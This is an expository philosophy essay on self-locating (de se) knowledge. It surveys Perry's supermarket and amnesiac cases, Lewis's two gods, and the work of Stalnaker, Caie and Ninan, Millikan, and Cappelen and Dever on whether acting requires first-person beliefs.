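# Self-locating (de se) knowledge: whether it can be passed on by testimony, and what follows for embedded agents

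## What is it to know something about yourself as yourself?

De se ("of oneself") knowledge is an agent's knowledge about itself as itself, which a person would express with "I", as in "I am the one making the mess" or "I am on the sixth floor". Knowing that it is noon now also counts, since it is knowledge of one's own place in the world. Philosophers of mind and language have argued about such knowledge since the 1960s because a third-person description of the world can seem to leave it out, however long and accurate the description is.

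The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Perry. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, up one side of a tall counter and down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry never saw the shopper. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

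Perry had believed all along, and correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The obvious account of what he learned at that moment is that *he* was making a mess, or as he would say, "I am making a mess". Perry argues that nothing can replace the "I". "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had taken himself to be de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well. Descriptions have the same problem. If he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he would still need to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not even fit him. If he had forgotten that he had shaved and that he had gone to a different store, the belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, while "I am making a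 mess" would remain true.

Words like "I", "you", "here" and "now" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. The same trouble arises with "now". In Perry's second case, a professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

The phrase "essential indexical" has misled some readers. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) explains that he was talking about what the word "now" or "I" conveys in an explanation, and that he never claimed that thinking requires an inner word of that kind. We can identify a de se belief as one its holder would express with "I" without settling what the belief consists of.

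### De dicto, de re and de se

Philosophers already had two categories for beliefs about people, and one of them might cover the shopper's belief. A de dicto belief is about whatever fits a description. A de re belief is about a particular person or thing, however one happens to describe it. In Perry's example, Patrick believes that the dean is wise but has never heard of Frank, who lives next door to the dean. We can report Patrick as believing that Frank's neighbor is wise if we mean the belief de re, because Frank's neighbor is the person his belief is about. This report would be wrong if we meant the belief de dicto, since Patrick has no such thought.

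A de re belief about a particular man, who happens to be himself, is not enough to make the shopper stop his cart. Perry shows this by adding mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, takes it for the messy shopper on the far side, points, and says truly, "He is making a mess." This is a de re belief about John Perry, held by John Perry, but it makes him push the cart faster. Perry is willing to count "I am making a mess" as expressing a de re belief too, so being de re cannot be what makes that belief stop the cart. In the mirror case he lacked a de se belief, a belief about himself as himself.

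Perry had already described a more extreme case in *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). An amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself, without knowing that it is his, and a detailed account of the library. However much he learns this way, he does not know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and that the place around him is aisle five on floor six.

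Lacking de se knowledge is often compared to having a map with no "you are here" arrow, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). Nothing on the map is wrong or missing, and more detail would not supply the arrow. In Perry's version, two lost campers trust the same guidebook and would mark all the same sentences in it "true", but they still disagree about which lake they are looking at. The map comparison can mislead, because the shopper knew where he was physically but didn't know that he was one of the messy shoppers. "Self-locating belief", the other usual name for de se belief, therefore has to cover more than beliefs about physical location. David Lewis invented a pair of all-knowing gods to examine whether the ignorance would remain even if the library contained every fact.

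Lingens still knows some things about himself. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) describes a soldier in a similar state, Elwood Fritchey, who wakes in a military hospital with no memory of his past. When the staff show him a list of soldiers from the battle, he can't say which one he is. But when a nurse brings in a tray of food, he says that he is hungry, and he knows whose mouth the food has to go into. Perry calls this "primitive self-knowledge". It consists of what one finds out by means that normally inform a creature about itself, such as feeling hunger, together with knowing how to act on oneself. So Elwood has plenty of de se knowledge, but he can't connect it with a name on the list. Perry thinks the rest of us differ from Elwood only in degree. Perry can pick out his own entry in the Palo Alto phone book, but he couldn't do so in a list of retired Stanford professors by university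 ID number.

### "He himself"

English speakers can report another person's de se beliefs with phrases such as "he himself". In a 1966 paper, the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that no name or description can replace "he himself" in a report of what someone knows or believes. *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'* (Shigeta 2010) sets out the argument with the sentence "The editor of *Soul* knows that he himself is a millionaire". Suppose the board of *Soul* has just appointed a new editor in a closed meeting and hasn't told him. He reads in the newspaper that the editor of *Soul* has inherited two million dollars, but still thinks he is poor. He knows that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire but not that he himself is. Or he might know about the two million dollars in his own bank account but believe that a penniless Dr. Jones is still the editor. Neither report implies the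 other. The same is true if the report uses the editor's name instead of his title, because he might have forgotten his name.

The same holds in the library. If Lingens reads in the biography that Lingens is a war veteran, someone watching him could truly report, "He believes that Lingens is a war veteran". It would be a mistake to infer "He believes that he himself is a war veteran", because that report credits Lingens with a thought he would express with "I".

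Knowledge is true, so we should be able to infer P from "A knows that P". But once "he himself is a millionaire" is separated from the sentence about the editor, "he himself" has nothing to refer back to. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe developed a computational analysis of belief and knowledge reports that deals with this problem. A program has to solve it to draw conclusions from reports of other people's knowledge.

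The logician Jaakko Hintikka thought that de re knowledge could do the work after all. On his analysis, to say that *a* knows that he himself is F is to say that there is someone who is in fact *a*, and whom *a* knows to be F:

∃x (x = a and *a* knows that x is F)

Castañeda replied with the example of a soldier called Quintus, who becomes a war hero, loses all memory of that period, and later writes the most authoritative biography of the hero. Quintus knows who the hero was better than almost anyone, but he doesn't know that he himself was the hero. Hintikka objected that this sets too low a standard for knowing who someone is, since real knowledge would let Quintus pick out an actual man. Shigeta therefore raises the standard as high as possible. In his version, Quintus reads a daily paper, the "Quintus Times", with complete and accurate reports from cameras that follow Quintus everywhere.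 His own memories turn false soon after he forms them, so they never match what he reads. The story is bizarre but seems consistent, and it leaves Hintikka few replies. He could require that Quintus be able to tell that the man in the paper is himself, but the analysis was supposed to explain what that ability is.

### Mistakes about who

Some first-person judgments can go wrong by picking out the wrong person, and some apparently can't. Imagine that you are in a tangle of bodies after an accident. You see a broken arm and judge, "My arm is broken." You could be right that the arm is broken and wrong about whose it is. Now suppose you feel a pain and judge, "I am in pain." Perhaps you could be wrong about whether the sensation is really pain, but it makes no sense to suppose that you are right that someone is in pain and have mistaken another person for yourself. The first judgment depends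 on recognising an arm as yours, and the second involves no recognising of anyone. The distinction goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, and in 1968 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker supplied the term for judgments of the second kind: they are immune to error through misidentification. (Whether Wittgenstein himself meant to endorse it is in dispute. Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that he did not, and *Wittgenstein and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification* defends the usual reading.)

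The immunity probably covers fewer judgments than it first seems to. Perry imagines a mad scientist who connects the nerves from your stomach to my brain and the nerves from mine to yours, so that the more I eat, the fuller you feel. If you then judge from the feeling that "my stomach is full", you are mistaken about whose stomach is full, but "I feel full" is still immune to that kind of error.

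### Worlds with and without a center

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, described without saying who or where one is in it. Suppose a very small world, *w*, has two shoppers in it at noon, Perry and Ruth. Perry's sack is torn and Ruth's is fine. A *centered world* is a possible world with an individual and a time marked, and we read it as "the world is like this, I am this individual, and it is now this time". So *w* gives two centered worlds at noon, (*w*, noon, Perry) and (*w*, noon, Ruth).

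An *uncentered proposition* has the same truth value for everyone in a given world. "Perry's sack is torn at noon" is true for both Perry and Ruth. A *centered proposition* can be true for one individual or time and false for another in the same world. "My sack is torn" is true at (*w*, noon, Perry), where the center is Perry at noon, and false at (*w*, noon, Ruth). If Perry mends the sack by 12:05, "My sack is torn" is also false at (*w*, 12:05, Perry), even though the world is still *w*. If Perry had forgotten his name, he could be right about every uncentered proposition in *w* and still be wrong about which center was his.

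Lewis held that people believe centered propositions. Perry held that they believe ordinary, uncentered ones, and that the state by which a person believes them makes the belief self-locating. Talk of centers is useful for describing the cases on either view.

Two more terms come from probability theory. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Conditionalization* is the rule that your new credence in a claim H, after learning E, should equal your old credence in H given E:

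new P(H) = old P(H given E) = old P(H and E) / old P(E)

If you think four shoppers are equally likely to have the only torn sack of sugar, your credence that any particular one has it is 1/4. If you then learn that one of them has no sugar, your credence for each of the other three rises to 1/3. This way of updating works well for claims like these. It is less clear how to apply it to "it is noon", which you can know at one moment and rightly give up at the next.

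*Testimony* is any telling by which a hearer may come to know something on a speaker's word, such as a biography or a remark across a supermarket aisle. Often the hearer ends up believing what the speaker believed. But if Perry tells Ruth, "I am making a mess", and she comes away with the belief that she would express in those words, she will check her own cart instead of his.

The logician Gottlob Frege concluded from such cases, in a 1918 essay, that each person is presented to himself in a way he is presented to no one else. A man who thinks "I am wounded" therefore has a thought that only he can grasp, and when he speaks to others he has to use "I" in some other sense, perhaps that of "he who is speaking to you". Perry finds this implausible. He sees no reason to think each of us has a simple aspect that nobody else has, and the same reasoning would require a special thought for every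 moment, available only at that moment, to go with "now". But he agrees with Frege that something here cannot be shared, since only Hume can know that he is Hume.

Yet people often learn things about themselves from what others tell them. In one of Perry's examples, his wife lets him know that he has lettuce in his teeth. He ends up with a belief about himself as himself, which she never had. Did she pass on de se knowledge, or something else that he turned into de se knowledge because he already knew she was talking to him? Whether testimony can pass on de se knowledge is the first of two questions in the following sections.

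The second is what follows for an *embedded agent*, which is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Examples are a person in a supermarket and a robot that plans its route on a warehouse map, where it appears as one of several moving dots. The robot may have a perfect map and still not know which dot it is. If the warehouse is full of identical robots running the same program, it may be hard to see how the robot could find out, or how much it needs to know before it can decide what to do.

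## Could you know every fact about the world and not know which person you are?

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, ruled out the explanation that Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, doesn't know who he is only because his library is incomplete. Lewis imagined two gods who live in the same world and know every uncentered proposition that is true in it. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know all this, but neither knows which of the two he is.

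Lewis suggests that the gods might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are seeing it from. That could explain how a god throws thunderbolts without noticing, which otherwise seems odd. We will call the god on the tallest mountain Anu and the other Bel.

### The argument from the gods

Until shortly before he wrote the paper, Lewis himself had thought that what we believe is always an uncentered proposition. His argument against that view goes roughly like this, where a "content" is whatever it is that someone believes or knows:

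1. There could be two gods who know every uncentered proposition that is true in their world, but who don't know which god they are.
2. If one of them found out, he would know more than he did before.
3. Knowing more always means knowing some further content.
4. There is no further uncentered proposition for the god to learn.
5. So some contents are not uncentered propositions.

Step 4 follows from step 1, so an opponent has to reject 1, 2 or 3. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker rejects step 1 because he thinks the gods are impossible. Perry can accept that the gods are possible but rejects step 3, because he thinks a god could come to hold an old piece of knowledge in a new way. Step 2 is harder to deny. Weber points out in *Being at the Centre* that even Stalnaker thinks people who locate themselves differently seem to differ cognitively.

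The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why arguments from ignorance tend to use cases as peculiar as that of the gods. Suppose Lingens thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading a biography of Lingens. Then he could find out where he is by learning that the bearded man in the plaid shirt is at Stanford. Lewis's defenders will reply that this helps only because Lingens already believes that *he* is the bearded man, which is a de se belief. That seems right, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that de se belief is special. The gods are useful because they already have every description and still don't know which god they are.

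They also help to separate this problem from an older one. An astronomer might not realise that the morning star is the evening star, and philosophers call cases of this kind Frege puzzles. Some think Lingens's problem is just another Frege puzzle. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, disagree, partly because objective information alone can solve a Frege puzzle but not a de se one. The astronomer can still learn more about the sky, whereas the gods already have all the objective information there is.

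### Lewis: believing is placing yourself in a group

Lewis answers that we believe properties, not propositions. He counts any set of possible beings as a property. In his view, to believe something is to *self-ascribe* a property, which means taking yourself to have it.

Even a belief about chemistry can be treated as a belief about yourself. Lewis's example is the belief that a certain glue dissolves in acetone. The glue dissolves in some possible worlds but not others, and everyone in a world where it dissolves has the property of living in such a world. If you believe that it dissolves, you are ascribing that property to yourself. Each uncentered proposition corresponds to exactly one property of this kind, so we can replace the proposition with the property without losing anything.

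However, there are more properties than propositions. Everyone in a world has the property of living in a world where the glue dissolves, or no one does, but Anu has the property of living on the tallest mountain while Bel, in the same world, does not. Lewis sees no reason why people could self-ascribe the first kind of property but not the second. On his view, all belief is de se, and a belief about glue is the special case where the self-ascribed property doesn't distinguish between people in the same world.

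We can say the same thing using centered worlds, since each property picks out the centered worlds whose marked individual has it. If we call the gods' world *W* and ignore times, what Anu knows at the start leaves open two possibilities:

{(*W*, Anu), (*W*, Bel)}

When he finds out who he is, only (*W*, Anu) is left. He has ruled something out without ruling out any world.

Lingens is better off than the gods because he can see the part of the library around him. He can therefore self-ascribe the property of being in a certain perceptual situation, and that belief is already de se. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person in the world is in that situation, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens on floor six, he can work out who he is. On Lewis's account, Lingens reaches this new de se belief by combining what he read with the de se belief he already had, not from third-person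 beliefs alone.

Lewis also shows why this matters for decisions. Suppose Lingens has learned that there are two lost amnesiacs, one on floor six at Stanford and one on a lower floor of the Widener library at Harvard, and that he is one of them. The Stanford amnesiac has to go down to get out, and the Widener amnesiac has to go up. Each might go either way, so there are four kinds of world, but Lingens has eight possibilities to consider because he could be either man in each. If both go down, the Stanford amnesiac gets out and the Widener amnesiac stays lost. Both outcomes occur in the same world, but Lingens cares a great deal which is his. A theory of his choice that uses only uncentered propositions cannot represent this difference. Lewis thinks decision theory can handle this with one change, attaching probabilities and values to centered worlds instead of worlds.

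### Perry: an old proposition in a new state

Perry keeps the ordinary proposition and complicates the believing instead. On his view, we need to know both which proposition someone believes and what *belief state* they are in when they believe it. The same belief state can lead different people to believe different propositions. We can think of it as a rule that takes a believer and gives back a proposition:

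"I am on the tallest mountain", held by *x* → the proposition that *x* is on the tallest mountain

If Anu finds out which god he is, he enters this state, and so he believes that Anu is on the tallest mountain. He already believed that proposition in the way that Bel also believes it, so only the state is new.

Lewis and Perry both applied their theories to a case that Perry had described in 1977. David Hume is alone in his study in 1775, thinking "I wrote the *Treatise*" (*A Treatise of Human Nature*). Heimson, who is a bit crazy and thinks he is Hume, sits alone in his own study and thinks the same words. We can suppose that his inner life at that moment is as much like Hume's as we please. Hume is right, but Heimson is wrong. If they believed the same uncentered proposition, they would either both be right or both be wrong, because they belong to the same world. Yet they seem to have something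 in common.

For Lewis, the two men's beliefs have the same content. Both men self-ascribe the property of having written the *Treatise*, but only Hume has it. Lewis thinks we assign contents to beliefs to describe what is going on in someone's head and how it leads to action, so if two heads match in every relevant way, the beliefs should match too.

For Perry, Hume and Heimson are in the same belief state but believe different things. Hume believes that Hume wrote the *Treatise*, which is true, and Heimson believes that Heimson wrote it, which is false. Perry can therefore agree with Lewis that the two believe alike in a sense.

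Heimson also believes that he *is* Hume, which raises a further problem for describing his belief using only sets of worlds. The proposition that Heimson is Hume is true in no possible world. Lewis says that Heimson's mistake is nothing like getting a sum wrong, where people do seem to believe something impossible. Being Hume is a possible property, since Hume had it, but Heimson lacks it.

Suppose Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that Heimson is Hume. The psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume, so he doesn't share the belief that Heimson shares with the real Hume. Perry can easily explain what Heimson and the psychiatrist agree about, because both believe the same proposition about Heimson. Lewis has to explain their agreement less directly. On his account, the psychiatrist self-ascribes something like the property of having a patient who is Hume, and that patient is in fact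 Heimson. The psychiatrist's belief about Heimson therefore depends on both his own state of mind and who is in front of him.

### Stalnaker: the gods are impossible

Stalnaker thinks Lewis gave up on uncentered propositions too quickly. He wants beliefs to have contents that a hearer can adopt unchanged from a speaker, and he argues that if you don't know who you are, you also don't know which world is actual.

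To explain what the gods don't know, Stalnaker needs a second world, *V*, exactly like *W* except that the gods have traded places. In *V*, Bel lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and Anu lives on the coldest one. Any description of the mountains and what happens on them would fit both worlds equally well, unless it named the gods or otherwise singled them out. Philosophers call such differences "haecceitistic", from the Latin for "thisness". On this account, if Anu wonders which mountain he is on, he is wondering whether *W* or *V* is actual, so he doesn't know every uncentered proposition.

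One drawback of Stalnaker's view is that it requires accepting haecceitistic differences. It also requires that people can have beliefs about these differences, and *Stalnaker on self-location II* (Schwarz 2015) explains how they could. Suppose Lingens thinks he is a man named Gustav Lauben and says, "I am sad". We can't describe his belief using worlds where Lingens is Lauben, because there aren't any. On Stalnaker's account, Lingens believes that whoever is producing *this very utterance* is sad, and in some worlds Lauben is producing it. Similarly, a god could wonder whether this particular thought is taking place on the tallest mountain.

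Lewis had already replied to a view of this kind. Suppose there is such a world as *V*, and that Anu knows he lives in *W*. *W* still has two mountains, and he could still wonder which one he is on. He knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", because he knows every proposition that is true in *W*. But if he were Bel, the same sentence would express a different proposition, one he knows to be false. So if he doesn't know which god he is, he doesn't know which of these propositions his sentence expresses.

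Stalnaker has to say that no one could be in that position. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* states his constraint formally. Let *R* connect a believer in a world to each centered world that their beliefs leave open, with individuals *a*, *b* and *c* and worlds *w* and *x*:

if (*w*, *a*) *R* (*x*, *b*) and (*w*, *a*) *R* (*x*, *c*), then *b* = *c*

So for all you know, you might be Perry in one world and Lingens in another, but each world can contain only one person you might be. This is enough to describe an ordinary case of amnesia. If Lingens feels hungry but can't rule out a world in which he is Perry and is hungry, while Lingens has just eaten, then he knows that he is hungry but doesn't know that Lingens is.

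The same paper treats the impossibility of the gods as intuitively plausible, but raises another problem for Stalnaker. He accepts the principle that people who know something also know that they know it, but this principle fails in his models on a simple account of what names and "knows" mean. Lingens can know that Lingens is hungry without knowing that Lingens knows it. That may be the right description of a man who has forgotten that he is Lingens, but then Stalnaker has to give up the principle or adopt a more complicated account of names.

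Schwarz's main objection is about where inquiry starts. Imagine two ideally rational people, A and B, who begin with no information and learn until they know everything, including who they are. A's only remaining possibility is then (*w*, A), and B's is (*w*, B). On Stalnaker's view, (*w*, B) can never have been a possibility for A, because she would then have had two candidates for herself in *w*. So before she had any evidence, A was already certain that if the world was like *w*, she was A. Schwarz finds this plainly wrong. Stalnaker might answer that people with no information are science fiction, but Schwarz thinks a good theory of how evidence supports belief needs them.

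Weber's objection involves people with plenty of information. Most of us give at least a little credence to the idea that the universe is symmetrical, or that history repeats itself forever. In such a world, several people would fit everything you believe about yourself, and it seems you could wonder which of them you were. Stalnaker can say that you would be wondering where *this* thought was happening, and that different answers correspond to different worlds. That reply is fair, but it assumes you can single out one thought among many identical ones, and it doesn't help with Schwarz's case.

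### What it takes to agree

Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, defend uncentered contents with an argument about agreement. They call Lewis's view *proprietism*, because it makes properties the objects of belief. *Propositionalism* is their name for the view that we believe uncentered propositions. (They set Perry aside, since he doesn't treat belief as a simple relation between a person and a content.)

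A propositionalist can simply say that two people agree when they believe the same proposition. A proprietist can't say that two people agree whenever they self-ascribe the same property, because Heimson and Hume both self-ascribe being Hume but disagree about who is Hume. It also seems too weak to say that two beliefs agree if they couldn't differ in truth value. Suppose a third man, Marcus, also believes that he is Hume. Neither Marcus nor Heimson could have been Hume, so both beliefs are false in every possible world, but the two men still seem to disagree about who is Hume.

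Caie and Ninan argue that any other definition will have problems too. They assume that when communication succeeds, the hearer could believe something that he *knows* would put him in agreement with the speaker. But suppose the hearer doesn't know whether he is the speaker. If he is, only the same belief would count as agreeing, but if he is someone else, that belief might be true of him and false of the speaker. So for many of the speaker's beliefs, the hearer could not adopt any belief and know that he was agreeing.

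They find a similar problem for people who know exactly who they are. Suppose Lingens knows that he is Lingens, but doesn't know whether the man talking to him is Lauben or Harold. The man believes that he is tired. If the man is Lauben, Lingens has to self-ascribe a property that Lingens has in exactly the worlds where Lauben is tired. If the man is Harold, Lingens has to self-ascribe one that Lingens has in exactly the worlds where Harold is tired. No single property fits both cases, yet surely the man could tell Lingens that he was tired.

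A proprietist can answer this last example by saying that Lingens should believe "The man talking to me is tired". Caie and Ninan rule this out because they assume that beliefs that agree must match in every possible world, including worlds where someone else is talking to Lingens. But it's natural to think that the two beliefs agree because of who is in fact talking. It also isn't clear that propositionalists do much better. They can tell Lingens to believe whatever proposition the man believes, but if Lingens can't tell whether it is about Lauben or Harold, he may not know which proposition that is.

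Caie and Ninan accept that people self-ascribe properties, and they want to explain self-ascription using beliefs in propositions. They agree with Stalnaker that those beliefs can't be the whole explanation. In Stalnaker's example, Albert is in the kitchen, Boris is in the basement, and each knows who and where both of them are. The two could believe all the same propositions, so some further fact has to explain why Albert takes himself to be in the kitchen and Boris takes himself to be in the basement.

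On the simpler of Caie and Ninan's two theories, the further fact is who the believer is. For Albert to self-ascribe being in the kitchen is just for him to believe that Albert is in the kitchen. But this makes it impossible not to know who you are. The proposition that Albert is Albert is true in every world, so Albert believes it trivially and thereby self-ascribes being Albert. Anu couldn't be ignorant either, since he knows that Anu lives on the tallest mountain and would therefore self-ascribe living there.

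Caie and Ninan therefore prefer a theory with some extra propositions. Anu would express one of them by telling Bel, "I am Anu and you are Bel", and another by saying, "I am Bel and you are Anu". These propositions are uncentered, so each is true for everyone or false for everyone, but even a complete description of the ordinary facts doesn't settle which is true. On this theory, Anu could know all the ordinary facts and still not know who he was. Step 1 of Lewis's argument is still false, strictly speaking, because Anu would be missing an uncentered proposition. What he self-ascribes depends on which propositions he believes, who he is, and which of the extra propositions are true.

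Heimson's case also comes out differently on this theory. When Heimson and Hume each believe "I am Hume", they believe incompatible propositions, which fits the feeling that they disagree. But then no two people can self-ascribe exactly the same things, even if their heads match perfectly, and Lewis thought that they could. The theory also needs a great many worlds. If there are two individuals, each ordinary world divides into at least two, and if there are ten, it divides into at least 10! = 3,628,800, one for each way of pairing the "I"s with the individuals. It is hard to say how these worlds would differ.

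### A missing content, or a missing way of holding one?

Philosophers disagree about what Anu is missing when he doesn't know which god he is. For Lewis, the missing content is a property: Anu lives on the tallest mountain but doesn't self-ascribe the property of living there. Stalnaker would say the missing content is an ordinary proposition, that the actual world is *W* and not *V*. On Caie and Ninan's preferred theory, it is one of their extra propositions. For Perry, Anu might already believe every proposition he needs, but he lacks the belief state that would lead him to say "I am on the tallest mountain".

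Weber argues that Perry is closer to Lewis than this suggests. Suppose each god finds out which god he is. Neither is now ignorant of anything, but Anu places himself on one mountain and Bel places himself on the other. A defender of uncentered contents could say they still believe different things, because only Anu can have the right sort of belief about Anu. Then the gods can't pass these beliefs to each other, although a main reason for wanting uncentered contents was that they could be shared. Perry can say instead that the gods are in different belief states. But if "content" means whatever explains how people act and how they take things to be, Perry's belief states serve as contents. And a belief state, like one of Lewis's properties, can be right for Anu and wrong for Bel in the same world.

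If Weber is right, Lewis and Perry disagree partly about which thing to call the content of a belief. Weber prefers Lewis's version because it is simpler and because we can assign probabilities to sets of centered worlds in the usual way. Lewis was sure that Perry's theory worked as well as his own, but he doubted that its extra complexity had any benefit.

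## Does an agent need first-person beliefs in order to act?

In an example from Perry, two hikers meet a bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names them John and David. The bear attacks John, who curls up into a ball, while David, who is watching, runs for help.

The two men agree that the bear is attacking John and not David, and that John will survive if he curls up. These shared beliefs can't explain why they behave differently. The explanation seems to be that John would say "A bear is attacking me" and David wouldn't. Perry changed his behavior in the supermarket because he found something out, but John and David have nothing to find out, since each knows who he is and who the other is.

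Torre and Weber, in *What is Special about De Se Attitudes?*, turn cases like this into an argument. Suppose Ani gets milk from the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some in there. Then anyone else with the same beliefs and desires should do the same, other things being equal. (They aren't equal if he is paralysed or afraid of fridges.) Now suppose that all beliefs and desires have uncentered propositions as their contents, and that anyone can share them. Then we can reason about the hikers as follows:

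1. John curls up because he believes that the bear is attacking John, wants John to survive, and believes that John will survive if John curls up.
2. David has the same beliefs and the same desire.
3. So David should curl up too, other things being equal.
4. But David runs for help.

One of the assumptions must be wrong. On Lewis's theory and on Perry's, the list leaves out a de se belief that John has and David lacks.

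People who call the indexical "essential" may mean any of three things:

- Language, including any inner language we think in, needs words like "I".
- Propositions need centers, because uncentered ones can't serve as the contents of all our beliefs.
- Agents need self-locating states in order to act.

Someone could reject one of these claims and accept another. Perry, for example, accepts self-locating states but doesn't put centers into propositions. *De Se Thinking and Modes of Presentation* likewise separates "Exceptionalism", the claim that de se beliefs require a new theory of belief, from "Essentialism", the claim that action requires de se beliefs. The sceptics have attacked all three claims, sometimes with the same example.

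### Millikan's private name

In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021, revised from a 1990 paper), Millikan argues that nobody thinks about herself using an indexical. To understand an indexical, you need some other way of finding out what it refers to. If a postcard says "I am having a good time now" but the signature and postmark are smudged, you know how the word "I" works, but you haven't received the message, because you don't know who was having a good time. Similarly, a shout of "here" in the dark is useless if you can't tell where sounds are coming from.

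Millikan's thoughts about herself don't work like this. A mind reader might have to check whose head a thought is in before knowing whom it is about, but she doesn't. So she suggests that her mental term for herself is more like a name, which she writes as "@RM". It is special because it is connected with her ability to directly control the behavior of the person it names. She could also have ordinary mental names for the same person, such as "Ruth Millikan". If she lost her memory, she might learn that a bear was approaching Ruth Millikan and do nothing, because she hadn't connected that name with "@RM".

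This explains the hikers without any indexicals. John believes that the bear is attacking "@John", and this belief directly leads him to curl up. David thinks of John under some ordinary name. But John still needs a way of thinking about himself that guides his movements as no other way does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Millikan has shown at most that creatures could have self-locating beliefs without indexicals. That is hardly an objection to her, since she herself calls these thoughts "indeed essential".

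*Putting I-Thoughts to Work* defends the older view that the self-concept is indexical. We use this concept to bring together information about ourselves, and the paper argues that this is better explained if the concept works like an indexical than if it works like a name. Both sides accept that people have a special self-concept but disagree about how it works.

Millikan goes further and suspects that people routinely act without representing themselves at all. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. No part of the dance stands for the hive, because bees never give directions from anywhere else. Similarly, you can see where a church is and walk towards it without seeing any part of yourself.

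### Is it just Superman and Clark Kent?

*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever 2017) defends and extends Cappelen and Dever's book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), which denies that there is anything special to explain about the role of first-person beliefs in action. The book retells Perry's story with a different discovery. A shopper wants to tell Clark Kent that he is making a mess. The shopper keeps passing Superman but can't find Clark Kent. Finally he realises that Superman *is* Clark Kent, and tells Superman to clean up after himself.

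The shopper's new belief, that Superman is making a mess, contains no "I", but it still changes what he does. So perhaps Perry's case is just another Frege puzzle, like the one about the morning star and the evening star. Magidor also argues for this view in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). She mainly argues against Lewis's claim that de se beliefs require us to replace possible worlds with centered ones.

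This objection may succeed against Lewis without showing that self-locating beliefs are ordinary. One solution to Frege puzzles is that people believe propositions under "guises", or ways of thinking about them. On that view, we could say that Perry came to believe an old proposition under a new guise. But the new guise is still a distinctive way of believing something, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, it is neither a description nor the "that guy" with which he might point at someone in a mirror. Shaw (2019) doesn't concede the point about propositions. He accepts that the Superman objection has real force against the classic examples, but he offers new cases of purely de se ignorance that he thinks escape it.

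One of Torre and Weber's two further replies is that the hikers aren't confused about anyone's identity. We could clear up the Superman shopper's confusion by telling him that two names belong to one man, but there is no such fact to tell John or David.

Their other reply concerns what a bystander can share. Suppose Susan is also in the supermarket. She could start out as ignorant about Superman as the shopper is, and then learn exactly what he learns. She can also share Perry's early belief that the messy shopper is making a mess. But when Perry realises that he is the one making the mess, it is hard to find a new belief that Susan could acquire with him. If she thought "I am making a mess", she would be wrong, and she may already have known that Perry was making one.

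I find the reply about the hikers more convincing because it doesn't depend on how we count beliefs. It also means the sceptics have to explain the hikers' case in some other way.

### Different beliefs or different abilities?

According to Cappelen and Dever, the hikers act differently because they have different abilities. Both men want John to curl up, but only John can make it happen just by intending it. David would have to do something else, such as shout at him.

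They call one version of this idea the Action Inventory Model. Every agent's many third-person beliefs and desires produce third-person intentions, such as the intention that John curl up. An agent also has an "inventory" of actions he can perform. When he notices that an intention matches something in his inventory, he acts on it, and otherwise the intention leads to no action.

Cappelen and Dever offer this only as a way an agent could work, because one possible counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an explanation of an action is *always* incomplete if it leaves out first-person beliefs. Several of their examples are deliberately strange. A god thinks "The door is closed", and the door closes. François believes that someone is about to shoot François, and a helpful god who sees this belief puts him under the table. An absent-minded executive called Jeeve Stobs says "Beer!",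 and his assistants find a beer and bring it to him, so he doesn't have to know where the beer is or where he is.

In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Understanding 'I'*, Cappelen and Dever return to a case in which Nora is in danger. Herman doesn't want her to get hurt and believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, so he closes it. Neither his desire nor his belief is about himself. Bermúdez had argued that such explanations must be incomplete, but Morgan objects that Bermúdez assumes every explanation of an action includes an attitude about the agent.

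In Magidor's example, as *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (Morgan 2023) explains it, Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. We already accept that she can do this without forming any intention about her shoulder blade, which her body moves for her. Perhaps her body can take over even earlier, so that she forms an intention only about Oxfam and none about herself.

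Morgan thinks this works for "I" but not for "now". We can ask why Ofra gave the money when she did and not an hour earlier. Perry's professor believed all morning that the meeting started at noon, so that belief doesn't explain why he got up at noon. Morgan concludes that intentional action requires thoughts about the present as present, even if it doesn't require thoughts about oneself. Millikan would probably agree that the professor needs a special thought, but she denies that it is indexical. In her view, the thought represents the time of the meeting by occurring at that time, just as the time of a beaver's tail splash represents the time of danger.

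Torre and Weber concede that some possible actions don't need de se beliefs, but they argue that our best theory of action has to include such beliefs because of cases like that of the hikers. This weaker claim seems the right one to argue about, since we can't learn much about John, who can't stop a bear by thinking about it, from the example of a god who can close doors that way.

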